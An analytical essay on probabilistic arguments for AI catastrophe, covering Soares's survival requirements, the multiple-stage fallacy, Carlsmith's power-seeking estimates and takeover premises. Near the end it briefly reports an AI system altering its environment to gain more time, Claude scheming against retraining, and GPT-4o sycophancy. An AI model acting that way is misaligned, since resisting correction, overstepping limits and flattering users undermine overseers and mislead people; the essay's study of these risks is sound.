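# The disjunctive argument for AI catastrophe and the correlation of institutional failures

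## The argument that survival needs many things to go right

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could reason in every field in which people reason, including the sciences. Researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous it would be, and much of the disagreement is about alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The most pessimistic researchers put the probability of doom above 90 percent. Doom, also called ruin, means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by misaligned AI.

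One of their reasons is a disjunctive argument, which holds that an outcome is likely because any one of several failures is enough to cause it. On this view, humanity survives advanced AI only if governments, AI companies and alignment researchers all get several separate things right. The argument comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be lethal. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, agreed with most of it but found that even people who had read it came away with a mistaken view.

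Soares, who posts as So8res on the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* in July 2022 to answer people who couldn't see how anyone could be confident of catastrophe. To them it sounded like a small target that humanity was unlikely to hit. He argues that survival is the small target, because most of the ways the future could go end in ruin. He estimates that ruin is more than 90 percent likely within our lifetimes, and he corrected people who thought he was arguing that ruin is improbable but so terrible that even a small chance deserves attention.

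### What has to go right

Soares sorts the requirements into three groups, one of which concerns the state of the world. There must be a way to use an early AGI to prevent the world's destruction that doesn't require more capability than developers can align at that stage. At least one leading organisation must know of this strategy and accept it. That organisation must then have time to build the system, align it and use it. Soares thinks this very likely requires either that the organisation is several years ahead of everyone else or that all the organisations capable of building AGI are cautious, friendly and careful not to pressure one another. Governments must also not stop the group that could have prevented the destruction through clumsy interference.

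The requirements on technical alignment are at least as demanding. The people working on it must have a central influence on how developers build AGI, rather than sitting in a separate department or institution. They must see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it. Unless they have a great deal of time, their work must either be easy to divide among many people working in parallel or need few sequential steps. They must also do much of it without an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one until they have finished.

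The teams that reach AGI first must also care about alignment in the right way. Soares's example of the wrong way is the belief that developers need only raise an AGI with kindness, because forcing values on it would make it hate them. The bureaucracy around those teams must be able to tell a real alignment solution from a fake one under immense social and time pressure, and quite possibly while its experts disagree. Staff must notice danger signs, and may need a lot of standing in the organisation to get anyone to act on them. The team must not split up and take the technology elsewhere, or leak the technology or the insights behind it, because a larger lead could mean three years to work on alignment instead of six months.

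The list has sixteen entries, some with conditions of their own, and Soares marks every group as incomplete. He assigns no probability to any entry. His figure of over 90 percent is an overall judgement based on a picture he describes as subtler than the list, which he calls a toy model. The list assumes that humanity will face an alignment problem under time pressure. Humanity might avoid the problem if, for instance, researchers first managed to run a faithful copy of a human brain on a computer. The chance of avoiding it in some such way sets a minimum for the probability of survival, which Soares thinks is low enough to leave his estimate above 90 percent.

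He also leaves out misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, so the 90 percent covers only misalignment. He reasons that a world that had cleared all of these hurdles would have fairly reasonable decision-makers, so he would consider the remaining dangers moderate.

Soares concedes that the entries "aren't totally disjunctive", because some can substitute for others. A good enough technical solution might remove the need for healthy team dynamics or worldwide coordination, so not every entry is strictly necessary. The post also gives little support for the individual entries, so a reader who doubts that one is necessary, or that it is hard to achieve, has to look elsewhere for the argument.

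### Why "all must succeed" means "any failure is enough"

Turning such a list into a probability takes two notions. The joint probability of A and B is the chance that both happen. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the chance of B on the supposition that A happens. A single rule connects them, and Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, uses it to analyse AI risk:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

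For three events, the same rule gives P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). Events are independent when learning that some of them have happened doesn't change the probabilities of the others. The conditional probabilities then equal the ordinary ones, so the joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities.

Let A be "the state of the world allows a good outcome", B "researchers solve alignment well enough" and C "the organisations act well". Soares's claim has the form "survival requires A and B and C". A statement that joins several parts with "and" is false exactly when at least one part is false, a principle that logicians know as De Morgan's law. So anyone who accepts that survival requires all three must also accept that doom follows if A fails, or B fails, or C fails. These are two wordings of one claim. It puts a ceiling on the probability of survival,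 since something outside the list could still go wrong after everything on it had gone right:

P(survival) ≤ P(A and B and C)

The two sides are equal only if the three requirements together are also sufficient. Soares roughly assumes this when he treats the remaining risks as moderate.

Suppose now that the three requirements are independent and that each has a 50 percent chance of being met. Survival is then like tossing three coins and needing three heads, so its chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent. At least one requirement fails the other 87.5 percent of the time. (Adding the three failure chances would give 150 percent, because it counts cases in which two or three fail together more than once.) Survival is therefore unlikely even though no single requirement is. If each requirement had a chance of about 46 percent, survival would fall to 10 percent. These results depend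 on the assumption of independence. If the three requirements always succeeded or failed together, a 50 percent chance for each would leave survival at 50 percent.

The same 50 percent odds can also give a hopeful answer. Grossi discusses a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who describe four layers of protection against destruction by AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful; humanity might ban the research; extremely powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us; or people might reliably detect and disable the systems with destructive goals. Doom requires all four layers to fail, and if each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. Any one of these layers is enough, whereas the items on Soares's list, apart from the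 exceptions he concedes, must all work. Much of the difference between an estimate near 6 percent and one near 90 percent can come from this choice of structure, even if the inputs are the same.

Much of the misunderstanding in this debate comes from disagreement about which outcome requires many separate things to happen. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, quotes Jack Rabuck on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's long interview with Yudkowsky, in which Patel kept calling the conclusion that AI will probably kill everyone "wild". Rabuck thought Patel saw the end of humanity as requiring many steps, so that preventing any one of them would save us, while Yudkowsky saw humanity's survival as requiring many steps. Each therefore thought the other was making the extraordinary claim and needed to provide the extraordinary evidence. Bensinger also repeats Yudkowsky's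 warning that ignorance does not justify even odds. For example, a lottery ticket does not have a 50 percent chance of winning just because it either wins or loses.

Bensinger does not think the disjunctive form settles the matter, and he gives a good counterexample. A rocket launch succeeds only if many things go right at once, yet NASA's launches usually succeed. One can infer little about the outcome from the number of requirements without also knowing how reliably the people in charge meet each one. In his view, the disjunctive form helps explain how somebody could rationally reach a very high estimate of the risk, given enough supporting evidence.

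### How this differs from a list of possible disasters

A catalogue of ways in which AI could go wrong also consists of alternatives, and is easily mistaken for an argument that doom is likely. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, published such a catalogue in July 2026 as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He asks the reader to imagine that the transition to AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and sorts the possible explanations into overlapping families. They include catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, the concentration of power in a few people's hands and a shift of world power towards authoritarian states. He calls the last family a "hot mess", in which many troubles combine and no single cause stands out. He guesses that if things do turn out badly, this will be the explanation.

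In the notation above, that guess is about P(hot mess | bad outcome), which can be high even if a bad outcome is unlikely. Barak calls himself an optimist and thinks a good outcome is more likely than not. Most of his families need no misaligned AI, so they fall outside the kind of doom Soares argues for. In the version of the hot mess Barak sketches, job losses sour the public on AI, computing power runs short, terrorists carry out a damaging attack with AI's help, and the US government keeps new models from general release. China then starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side strikes first. Each of these events is survivable and the disaster requires the combination, whereas in Soares's argument one failure is enough.

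In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Yudkowsky tell one story of extinction. They say in the online *Resources for Part II* that the story is not a prediction, because a few plausible choices by the storyteller are enough to make any particular route improbable. But they argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it when many routes lead there. This claim needs a reason why the routes converge, and listing more routes doesn't supply one, since a hundred routes with a chance of one in ten thousand each add up to at most one percent. Soares's requirements for survival are an attempt to give that reason. If survival depends on every one of them, then every route on which any of them goes unmet leads to the same outcome.

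### The premise about defeating humanity

That "if" drew the sharpest criticism in the comments. On the day the post appeared, a reader writing as titotal objected that it tacitly assumed an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Soares treated this as close to certain and never listed it as a premise. The reader, who thought the probability quite low, added that the post conflated the alignment problem with existential risk, since an AI might do things that people do not want without causing extinction.

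Doom has requirements too: somebody must build a misaligned system, that system must act against humanity, and it must win. If any of these is missing, humanity survives, perhaps after a "warning shot", a serious failure that prompts a better response. The claim that survival requires A, B and C therefore rests on an unstated premise, that a failure of any one of them reliably brings about everything doom requires. If such a failure leads to doom only half the time, and humanity otherwise survives, the 87.5 percent chance of doom in the worked example falls to about 44 percent. Leaving aside a gradual loss of control that nobody resists, the chance of doom can exceed 90 percent only if the chance that a failure leads to doom also exceeds 90 percent.

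Bensinger replied on 4 August 2022 that his basic reason for the premise was the poor quality of human intelligence. He argued that people's ability to do science is an accidental by-product of evolution, which had barely begun to select for it. The average person cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally in under a second, although the task is simple. A mind that could hold a hundred complex mathematical structures in mind at once might find whole fields that networks of separate human brains would miss. His main empirical case was the board game Go, where the last win by a professional over the best AI came about a year after an AI first beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program of 2017, then overtook some 2,500 years of human study after roughly 72 hours of playing against itself. He also guessed that the world already had more than enough computing power to run an AGI.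 He asked titotal whether these points were enough to predict that at least one early AGI would be capable of defeating humanity if alignment failed. By "early" he meant within about five years of the first systems that could do all the work of human engineers in some hard science.

The wording "at least one" makes the premise easier to satisfy, since a single capable system among many would be enough. But the evidence from Go bears mostly on an earlier step. Go has fixed rules, complete information and practice games that are easy to run, and Bensinger called it a strong hint, but not proof, for science that depends on physical data. Winning a conflict with humanity also requires materials, experiments and some way of acting unnoticed, and the speed with which programs mastered Go is weak evidence about those. In his 2023 essay, Bensinger also made the claim of superiority disjunctive, arguing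 that speed, mathematical ability, the capacity to grow with more hardware and skill at improving that hardware would each be enough to carry an AI past people. He also answers titotal's second point there, arguing that a plan to achieve something very hard generally works better if it gathers resources and removes threats, and that humans both consist of usable resources and could build a rival AI. This argument concerns why a misaligned system would want to go so far, and it holds only for systems that pursue very ambitious goals.

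Other writers have since treated the premise separately. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that an AI attack could succeed against the combined forces of the whole world. By defeat he meant that the AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Chapter 6 of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, titled "We'd Lose", is also about the premise. In 2022 another commenter, RAB, had pointed to other routes to survival that the list omits: a warning shot followed by a huge effort, AGI arriving later than MIRI expected, or a slow rise in capabilities.

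### Soares's answer on correlation

Soares anticipated the objection that his argument commits the multiple-stage fallacy, which he had warned others about. The fallacy is to make an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages and giving each a moderate probability, and his long list of conditions for survival seems to do this. He agrees that the conditions are not independent and that the chance of survival is greater than the product of their probabilities, since solving one problem would be evidence that humanity can solve the others. But he thinks the conditions are correlated because the world is "derpy", and he cites the American government's handling of COVID-19. This is the competence premise, the claim that humanity's institutions are generally too incompetent to handle advanced AI well. However many conditions he adds, the probability of survival cannot fall below the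 probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that probability is small. He says the whole argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else.

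## How the number of stages changes the estimate

Yudkowsky described the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, and his main example was a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 Nate Silver, of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver reasoned that Trump had to get through six stages: the free-for-all among the candidates, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage, and six 50 percent chances multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent.

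Yudkowsky objected to Silver's numbers for the last stages. He allowed that a low forecast might have been reasonable in advance, and one surprising result doesn't refute a forecast of 2 percent. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and betting markets implied a 75 percent chance that he would win the nomination. Silver's scheme implied 25 percent, since two stages remained at 50 percent each. The market price fits something like an 80 percent chance of collecting enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention. Those numbers would have looked overconfident in 2015, but the calculation required the chances of passing the last two stages given that Trump had already passed the first four. A candidate who had beaten expectations four times was probably much stronger than Silver had thought.

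### The three errors and Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky traced the fallacy to three errors, which the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2016) quoted in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* before answering them. The most important is a failure to condition. Each stage's probability should assume that every earlier stage has happened, but people tend to give the probability as it looks to them now. Even someone who knows the rule will probably adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes one's beliefs less than living through it. Another error is to ignore alternative routes. If an outcome can happen without one of the listed stages, the product leaves out part of its probability. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the total, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages.

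None of these errors lies in the multiplication, which is valid for any events as long as the probabilities are conditional. With the right inputs, the number of stages makes no difference at all. If a stage with an 80 percent chance splits into two equally likely halves, each half must have a chance of about 89 percent, because 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. The estimate goes wrong when someone splits the stage and gives each half the 80 percent that belonged to the whole, which makes 64 percent. Repeating this across a long list has large effects:

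| Chance given to each stage | Product of 3 stages | Product of 6 stages | Product of 16 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 19% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 44% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 85% |

If the stages lead to doom, the products are probabilities of doom. If they are requirements for survival, the products are probabilities of survival.

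Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had said so in a footnote. He conceded that updating far enough is hard, but said he had tried. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would very likely have cheap and powerful computers. Among other routes, he gave reviving the frozen body itself less than a 0.1 percent chance, because the chemicals that protect it during freezing are so toxic. He admitted that his first version had too many categories of "other" failure, which together came to 75 percent, and he had corrected this. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to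 work and had chosen beforehand the probability at which he would sign up.

Yudkowsky advised against ever reasoning in this way. Kaufman thought two bad examples, Silver's and his own, were too few to condemn a method that businesses use all the time. To predict how many people will buy something, a company estimates the share who get through each step of the purchase and multiplies. Kaufman said that this does much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison supports him only partly, because a company can count the people who reach each step and the people who go on, so each rate already takes the earlier steps into account. Nobody can count the civilisations that built AGI and then solved alignment, and the estimates in this debate come from judgement alone.

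Silver's account of his mistake is milder than Yudkowsky's. Fortune (2016) reported that he had raised Trump's chances to 12 or 13 percent by early January, before anyone had voted. In *How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump* (2016), Silver wrote that 2 or 5 percent had been too low but that 10 or 15 percent would have been entirely appropriate. Business Insider quoted his explanation that the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model. An overall chance of 10 to 15 percent implies roughly 68 to 73 percent for each of six equally likely stages. On Silver's view, then, moderate probabilities for each stage had made his estimate several times too low, but a careful forecaster in 2015 should still have bet against Trump.

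### Carlsmith's 5 percent and Soares's 77 percent

The same dispute arose over the best-known attempt to estimate AI risk in stages, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He then stated six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

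Soares answered in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he also filled in the six premises with quick figures of his own:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
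| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 69%** |

Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10 percent. Raising only the premise about permanent loss of power, from 40 to 78 percent, moves the product about that far, nearly doubling it. He had told Soares that he was thinking of raising that premise, because AI doing a trillion dollars of damage might be more strongly correlated with AI taking over than he had allowed.

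Soares thought the numbers in Carlsmith's report came mostly from its format. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent, and three steps give 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. Soares found Carlsmith's 5 percent suspiciously close to the geometric mean of the two. He thought the later probabilities should be far more extreme, because if one or two surprising stages have already happened, some underlying force probably makes the rest likely too. Adding more stages should then hardly change the estimate.

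Carlsmith's appendix offers a partial test of this diagnosis by compressing the argument into three premises: APS systems become feasible, aligned ones are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones, and the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe. His answer was again about 5 percent. If his numbers had merely been drifting towards 50 percent, the shorter version should have given something closer to 12.5 percent, the product of three 50 percent stages. Three stages that multiply to 5 percent have a geometric mean of about 37 percent, which reflects a substantive opinion that catastrophe is unlikely. He may have chosen the second set of numbers to agree with the first, so the test is weak, but the format can't explain the agreement by itself.

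Soares's own estimates show the effect more plainly. For three premises he gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He guessed that six premises would give a lower total, tried it, and got 69 percent. Both versions start with 85 percent for building the systems, so the difference comes from the later premises, which multiply to 90 percent in the short version and 81 percent in the long one. He was answering the same question on the same occasion, but became more optimistic because he had more premises to estimate. Soares took this as evidence that even 77 percent was too low, since his own figures were subject to the bias he was describing.

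Still, eight points is a small part of the gap between 5 and 77 percent. If APS systems become feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's figures give about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe and Soares's shorter list gives 90 percent. The largest differences in the table are on two premises. Carlsmith gives 40 percent to the premise that alignment is much harder and Soares gives it 90, while for the premise that power-seeking ends in permanent loss of control the figures are 40 and 95. Using Soares's numbers for just these two premises would raise Carlsmith's total from 5 to 27 percent. The disagreement about whether people would want to build such systems hardly matters by comparison, since raising Carlsmith's figure for that premise to 100 percent increases his total only from 5.1 to 6.4 percent.

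Carlsmith didn't accept that breaking an argument into more stages inherently distorts the estimate. In his replies to Soares he argued that each argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, which a good formulation should capture. He gave the example of a prediction that next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. This prediction really does require several unrelated events, so it is right to multiply their probabilities. Other arguments only seem to require several unrelated events. If Trump's skill as a campaigner drives his success at every stage, the analyst should make that skill a premise and estimate its probability, while leaving some chance that Trump wins without it. On this view the argument for AI catastrophe has at least two or three separate steps, because AI must arrive and then kill or disempower us, and reasonable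 people can have fairly separate doubts about the two.

Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought Carlsmith had mistaken which kind this one was. No rule about how many stages to use will settle that disagreement. Carlsmith's standard, that the analyst should divide the argument into its natural stages, is therefore hard to apply. It includes no way to check that the divisions are in the right places, and someone who already expects survival will divide the argument differently from someone who expects doom.

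### The same bias in the other direction

Carlsmith had anticipated part of the criticism by also restating his argument as one that catastrophe would not happen. Soares replied that this checks nothing, because someone who gives each of the six premises even odds will find a 63 in 64 chance that at least one is false, which is the same as a 1 in 64 chance that all six are true. He said a real check would be to write down a conjunctive account of survival and try to reconcile it with the conjunctive account of catastrophe.

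Soares's example had three requirements for humanity to reach 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers who are competently concerned about it. Someone trying to be modest might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own numbers. He wanted to show that the same modesty that had made doom look unlikely makes survival look unlikely when one lists the requirements for survival instead.

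Carlsmith answered that the result depends mainly on the claim that humanity needs all three conditions, which clearly doesn't deserve 100 percent confidence. For instance, humanity might survive with less than 20 years, and a moderately competent research community might solve a fairly easy problem. Even a 20 percent chance of surviving when at least one condition fails would raise the total chance of survival from 22.5 to 38 percent.

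A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed the name "reverse multiple-stage fallacy" for a similar mistake about routes to an outcome. When routes are mutually exclusive, meaning that at most one can happen, the probability of the outcome is the sum of their probabilities, so small overestimates for many routes add up to a large one for the outcome. If ten routes each have a 2 percent chance, the outcome has a 20 percent chance, but an analyst who gives each route a reasonable-sounding 6 percent will report 60 percent. The contributor observes that people rarely do this sum explicitly, and instead say that the case is disjunctive and leave the reader to overestimate the total. The criticism doesn't apply to every disjunctive argument, since the routes may be as likely as the author thinks.

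The probability of meeting all sixteen requirements on Soares's list is a product, so the bias there takes the form of underestimating the chance of meeting each one. Someone who adds up too many routes may eventually pass 100 percent and notice the mistake, but a product of probabilities always looks like a legitimate probability. If the requirements were independent and humanity met each with 90 percent probability, it would survive 19 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, it would survive 85 percent of the time, yet very few people have a sense of the difference between 90 and 99 percent for a claim such as "the leading team will notice danger signs". Soares himself never multiplied, but a reader who finds his list persuasive because it is long may be underestimating the chance of meeting each requirement.

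### Five stages and 2.6 percent

The argument came back after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply. The reviewer had described five things that could prevent doom, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

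- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems far more capable than people that pursue goals (10 percent).
- Ordinary training turns out to be enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment (70 percent).
- Researchers solve alignment with more sophisticated methods (70 percent).
- An AI tries something terrible before it is strong enough to succeed, and people shut the technology down (60 percent).
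- A misaligned superintelligence proves unable to kill or disempower everyone (20 percent).

Doom requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. The reviewer still considered this figure insanely high for a risk to everyone alive. He said he wasn't committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because he had conditioned on the earlier failures. He also thought the comparison with Silver failed, because a candidate who had passed three stages would very likely pass the others, while an AI that was misaligned and had given no warning would still be far from certain to kill everyone.

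Harms thought that all three of the errors Yudkowsky described were present anyway. The conditioning was faulty, in his view, because one reason given for optimism about advanced alignment methods was that developers could direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the behaviour its trainers want. The advanced methods stage assumes that such training has already failed, so the same evidence was counted twice. Harms also asked why the two alignment stages were separate. Merged, they give alignment a 91 percent chance of working, because the second stage adds 70 percent of the 30 percent left by the first. The merger leaves the 2.6 percent estimate unchanged, but few people who would accept 70 percent twice would give 91 percent to the claim that developers will solve alignment in time and use the solution in every system that matters. A reader who put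 70 percent on the merged stage would get 8.6 percent for doom.

He also listed routes to doom that the stages leave out. Even if most superintelligences are aligned, a single rogue one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all life. People might also gradually lose power as AI outcompetes them, without any attack. The harms also included deliberate misuse, which the reviewer had counted separately at about 8 percent and which falls outside doom as defined here.

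Harms argued against moderate probabilities by objecting to the reviewer's remark that an outside view, which estimates from the general run of similar cases rather than the details of this one, leaves considerable uncertainty about many steps. Harms imagined a person who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then whether it will survive 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on for a hundred years. The person knows nothing particular about 2093 and thinks 99 percent is a reasonable guess for that year, as for the others. But 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.37, so these modest-sounding guesses imply a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone. At 99.9 percent a year, the chance would be less than 10 percent. By 2093, the world would have lived with superintelligence for 67 years and presumably learned something about how to do so,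 which a guess from general ignorance ignores.

Harms meant the example as a criticism of an optimist, but it lists conditions for survival and is a clear case of the reverse fallacy. It therefore counts equally against a pessimist who thinks a long list of requirements makes survival unlikely. Harms came close to this fallacy himself when he discussed the warning-shot stage. He divided it into five conditions: the AI must be scary, and people must notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He recalled the reviewer's own observation that five steps at 80 percent each come to about one in three, and called the reviewer's 60 percent insanely overconfident. But he gave no reason for assigning 80 percent to each condition once the earlier ones hold. People who had just fought and beaten a murderous AI might be very likely to ban it. In any case,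 replacing 60 percent with 33 percent raises the reviewer's total only from 2.6 to 4.4 percent.

Harms would replace the five stages with two ways to avoid doom. Humanity might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning shot, or it might build it and things might still turn out fine. He prefers this division partly because he reads the book as a claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so he doesn't count the chance of a ban as an argument against it. By the reviewer's own figures, there is about a 15 percent chance that humanity either never builds superintelligence or shuts it down, and about a 3 percent chance of doom in the remaining 85 percent of futures. Harms thinks anybody who puts that second probability below 5 percent is overconfident or uninformed. The number of stages therefore explains little of their disagreement, which is almost as large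 with two stages.

### What the numbers rest on

The reviewer's figures imply an 82 percent chance that developers build superintelligence and alignment works. His optimism depends far more on alignment than on the other stages. If he put the combined chance of alignment at 50 percent instead of 91, his estimate of doom would be 14 percent, and at 10 percent it would be 26 percent. The remaining difference from MIRI's position depends on warning shots and on whether a misaligned AI could win. To reach a 90 percent chance of doom with these five stages, a reader would need to assign an average probability of about 98 percent to the outcome that leads toward doom at each stage.

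Reviewers have divided the book's argument into different numbers of steps, but their versions require a reader to believe mostly the same things. A review on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, listed three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* found three explicit premises, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend at length, and two implicit ones, which they hardly defend. The explicit premises are that a superintelligence could destroy us, that it would almost surely want something whose pursuit destroys us, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

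Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how long people will have with dangerous systems that can't yet overpower humanity, and this affects both of the premises on which their numbers differ most. Soares expects developers to do the hard part of alignment between the arrival of the first sufficiently capable AGI and the time someone deploys one, which he thinks is too short even for a problem of ordinary difficulty. He also expects few warning shots, because he thinks few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith expects researchers to have years to work with systems capable enough to teach them something about the real problem, and he expects delays before anyone deploys such systems widely. He also said that he gives more weight than Soares to the hopeful possibility on many separate questions, and that these doubts add up.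 His low total therefore reflects doubts about many of Soares's claims, and these would remain even if six stages were shown to be too many.

Bentham's Bulldog and Harms disagree mostly about what we can infer from current AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog observes that they are generally friendly, and that the reasoning they write out before answering contains no serious plans to take over the world. He concludes that training them to behave well mostly works. Harms replies that training on human approval rewards a system for telling people what they want to hear, and cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became sycophantic. He would not expect present systems to plan a takeover even if they were misaligned, because such thoughts bring no reward during training and the systems have little strategic awareness. The absence of such plans therefore does little to show which view is right. Harms expects smaller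 signs first, such as attempts to gain resources or avoid changes to a system's goals. His examples are Sakana's "AI Scientist", which altered its environment to give itself more time, and a case in which Anthropic's model Claude schemed to protect itself from being retrained.

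## What correlation does to a chain of safeguards

Soares admits that his requirements are correlated, so multiplying their separate chances won't give the right probability of survival. Correlation can make survival more or less likely, depending on whether the safeguards are necessary or redundant. Most of the items on Soares's list are necessary, meaning that all of them must work. The four layers of protection that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe are redundant, meaning that any one of them is enough. If each safeguard's own chance of working stays the same, positive correlation makes it more likely that all the necessary safeguards work and less likely that at least one redundant safeguard works.

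If two safeguards each work half the time and are independent, both work at once 25 percent of the time and at least one works 75 percent of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, each of these figures becomes 50 percent. Correlation therefore helps when both safeguards are necessary, because their successes coincide more often. It hurts when either one would be enough, because people are unprotected only when both fail, and that also happens more often.

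### What the separate chances already settle

The probability that a safeguard works, whatever happens to the others, is its marginal probability. The marginals don't determine the chance that several safeguards all work, but they limit it. For n safeguards with marginals p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all work) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one works) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

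The upper limit in the first line holds because the safeguards can't all work more often than the least reliable one does. The lower limit holds because the probability that at least one safeguard fails can't exceed the sum of the individual failure probabilities. The second line follows by the same reasoning. These limits go back to George Boole's 1854 work on logic and are now named after Maurice Fréchet. They hold however the safeguards depend on one another, and each can be reached under some form of dependence.

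For a long list of requirements, the limits on the chance of meeting them all are often very wide. The 19 percent chance of meeting sixteen requirements at 90 percent each assumed independence. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent. At 99 percent each, it must be between 84 and 99 percent, so correlation matters little if every requirement is nearly certain to be met.

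Correlation also matters little if one requirement is very unlikely to be met. Someone who gives a single necessary requirement a 5 percent chance of being met must put the chance of survival at 5 percent or less, whatever the other requirements are and however they are correlated. A pessimist who could establish one such requirement would not need the others. The length of the list matters only when each requirement has a moderate chance of being met, and then correlation can change the answer greatly.

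### When the product is a minimum

The limits don't show whether the true value lies above or below the product. A theorem from reliability engineering settles this for many cases. *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) introduced a strong form of positive dependence called association. Each component has a variable that equals 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Some quantities that depend on these variables, such as the number of working components, never fall when one of the variables rises. The components are associated if every pair of such quantities has a covariance of zero or more, which means that high values of one don't tend to accompany low values of the other.

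The result takes only a few steps. Whether the first component works is one such quantity, and whether all the remaining components work is another. Because their covariance is not negative, the chance that all the components work is at least the chance that the first works multiplied by the chance that all the others do. Repeating the step on the remaining components gives

P(all work) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

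Esary and colleagues also showed that if a set of components is associated, the corresponding failures are associated as well. The same inequality then applies to failures, so the chance that every component fails is at least the product of the separate chances of failure. For redundant components this makes the figure for independence a maximum:

P(at least one works) ≤ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

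When the components are independent, both inequalities become equalities. The 1966 proofs covered variables with finitely many possible values, and *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) extended the definition to random variables in general.

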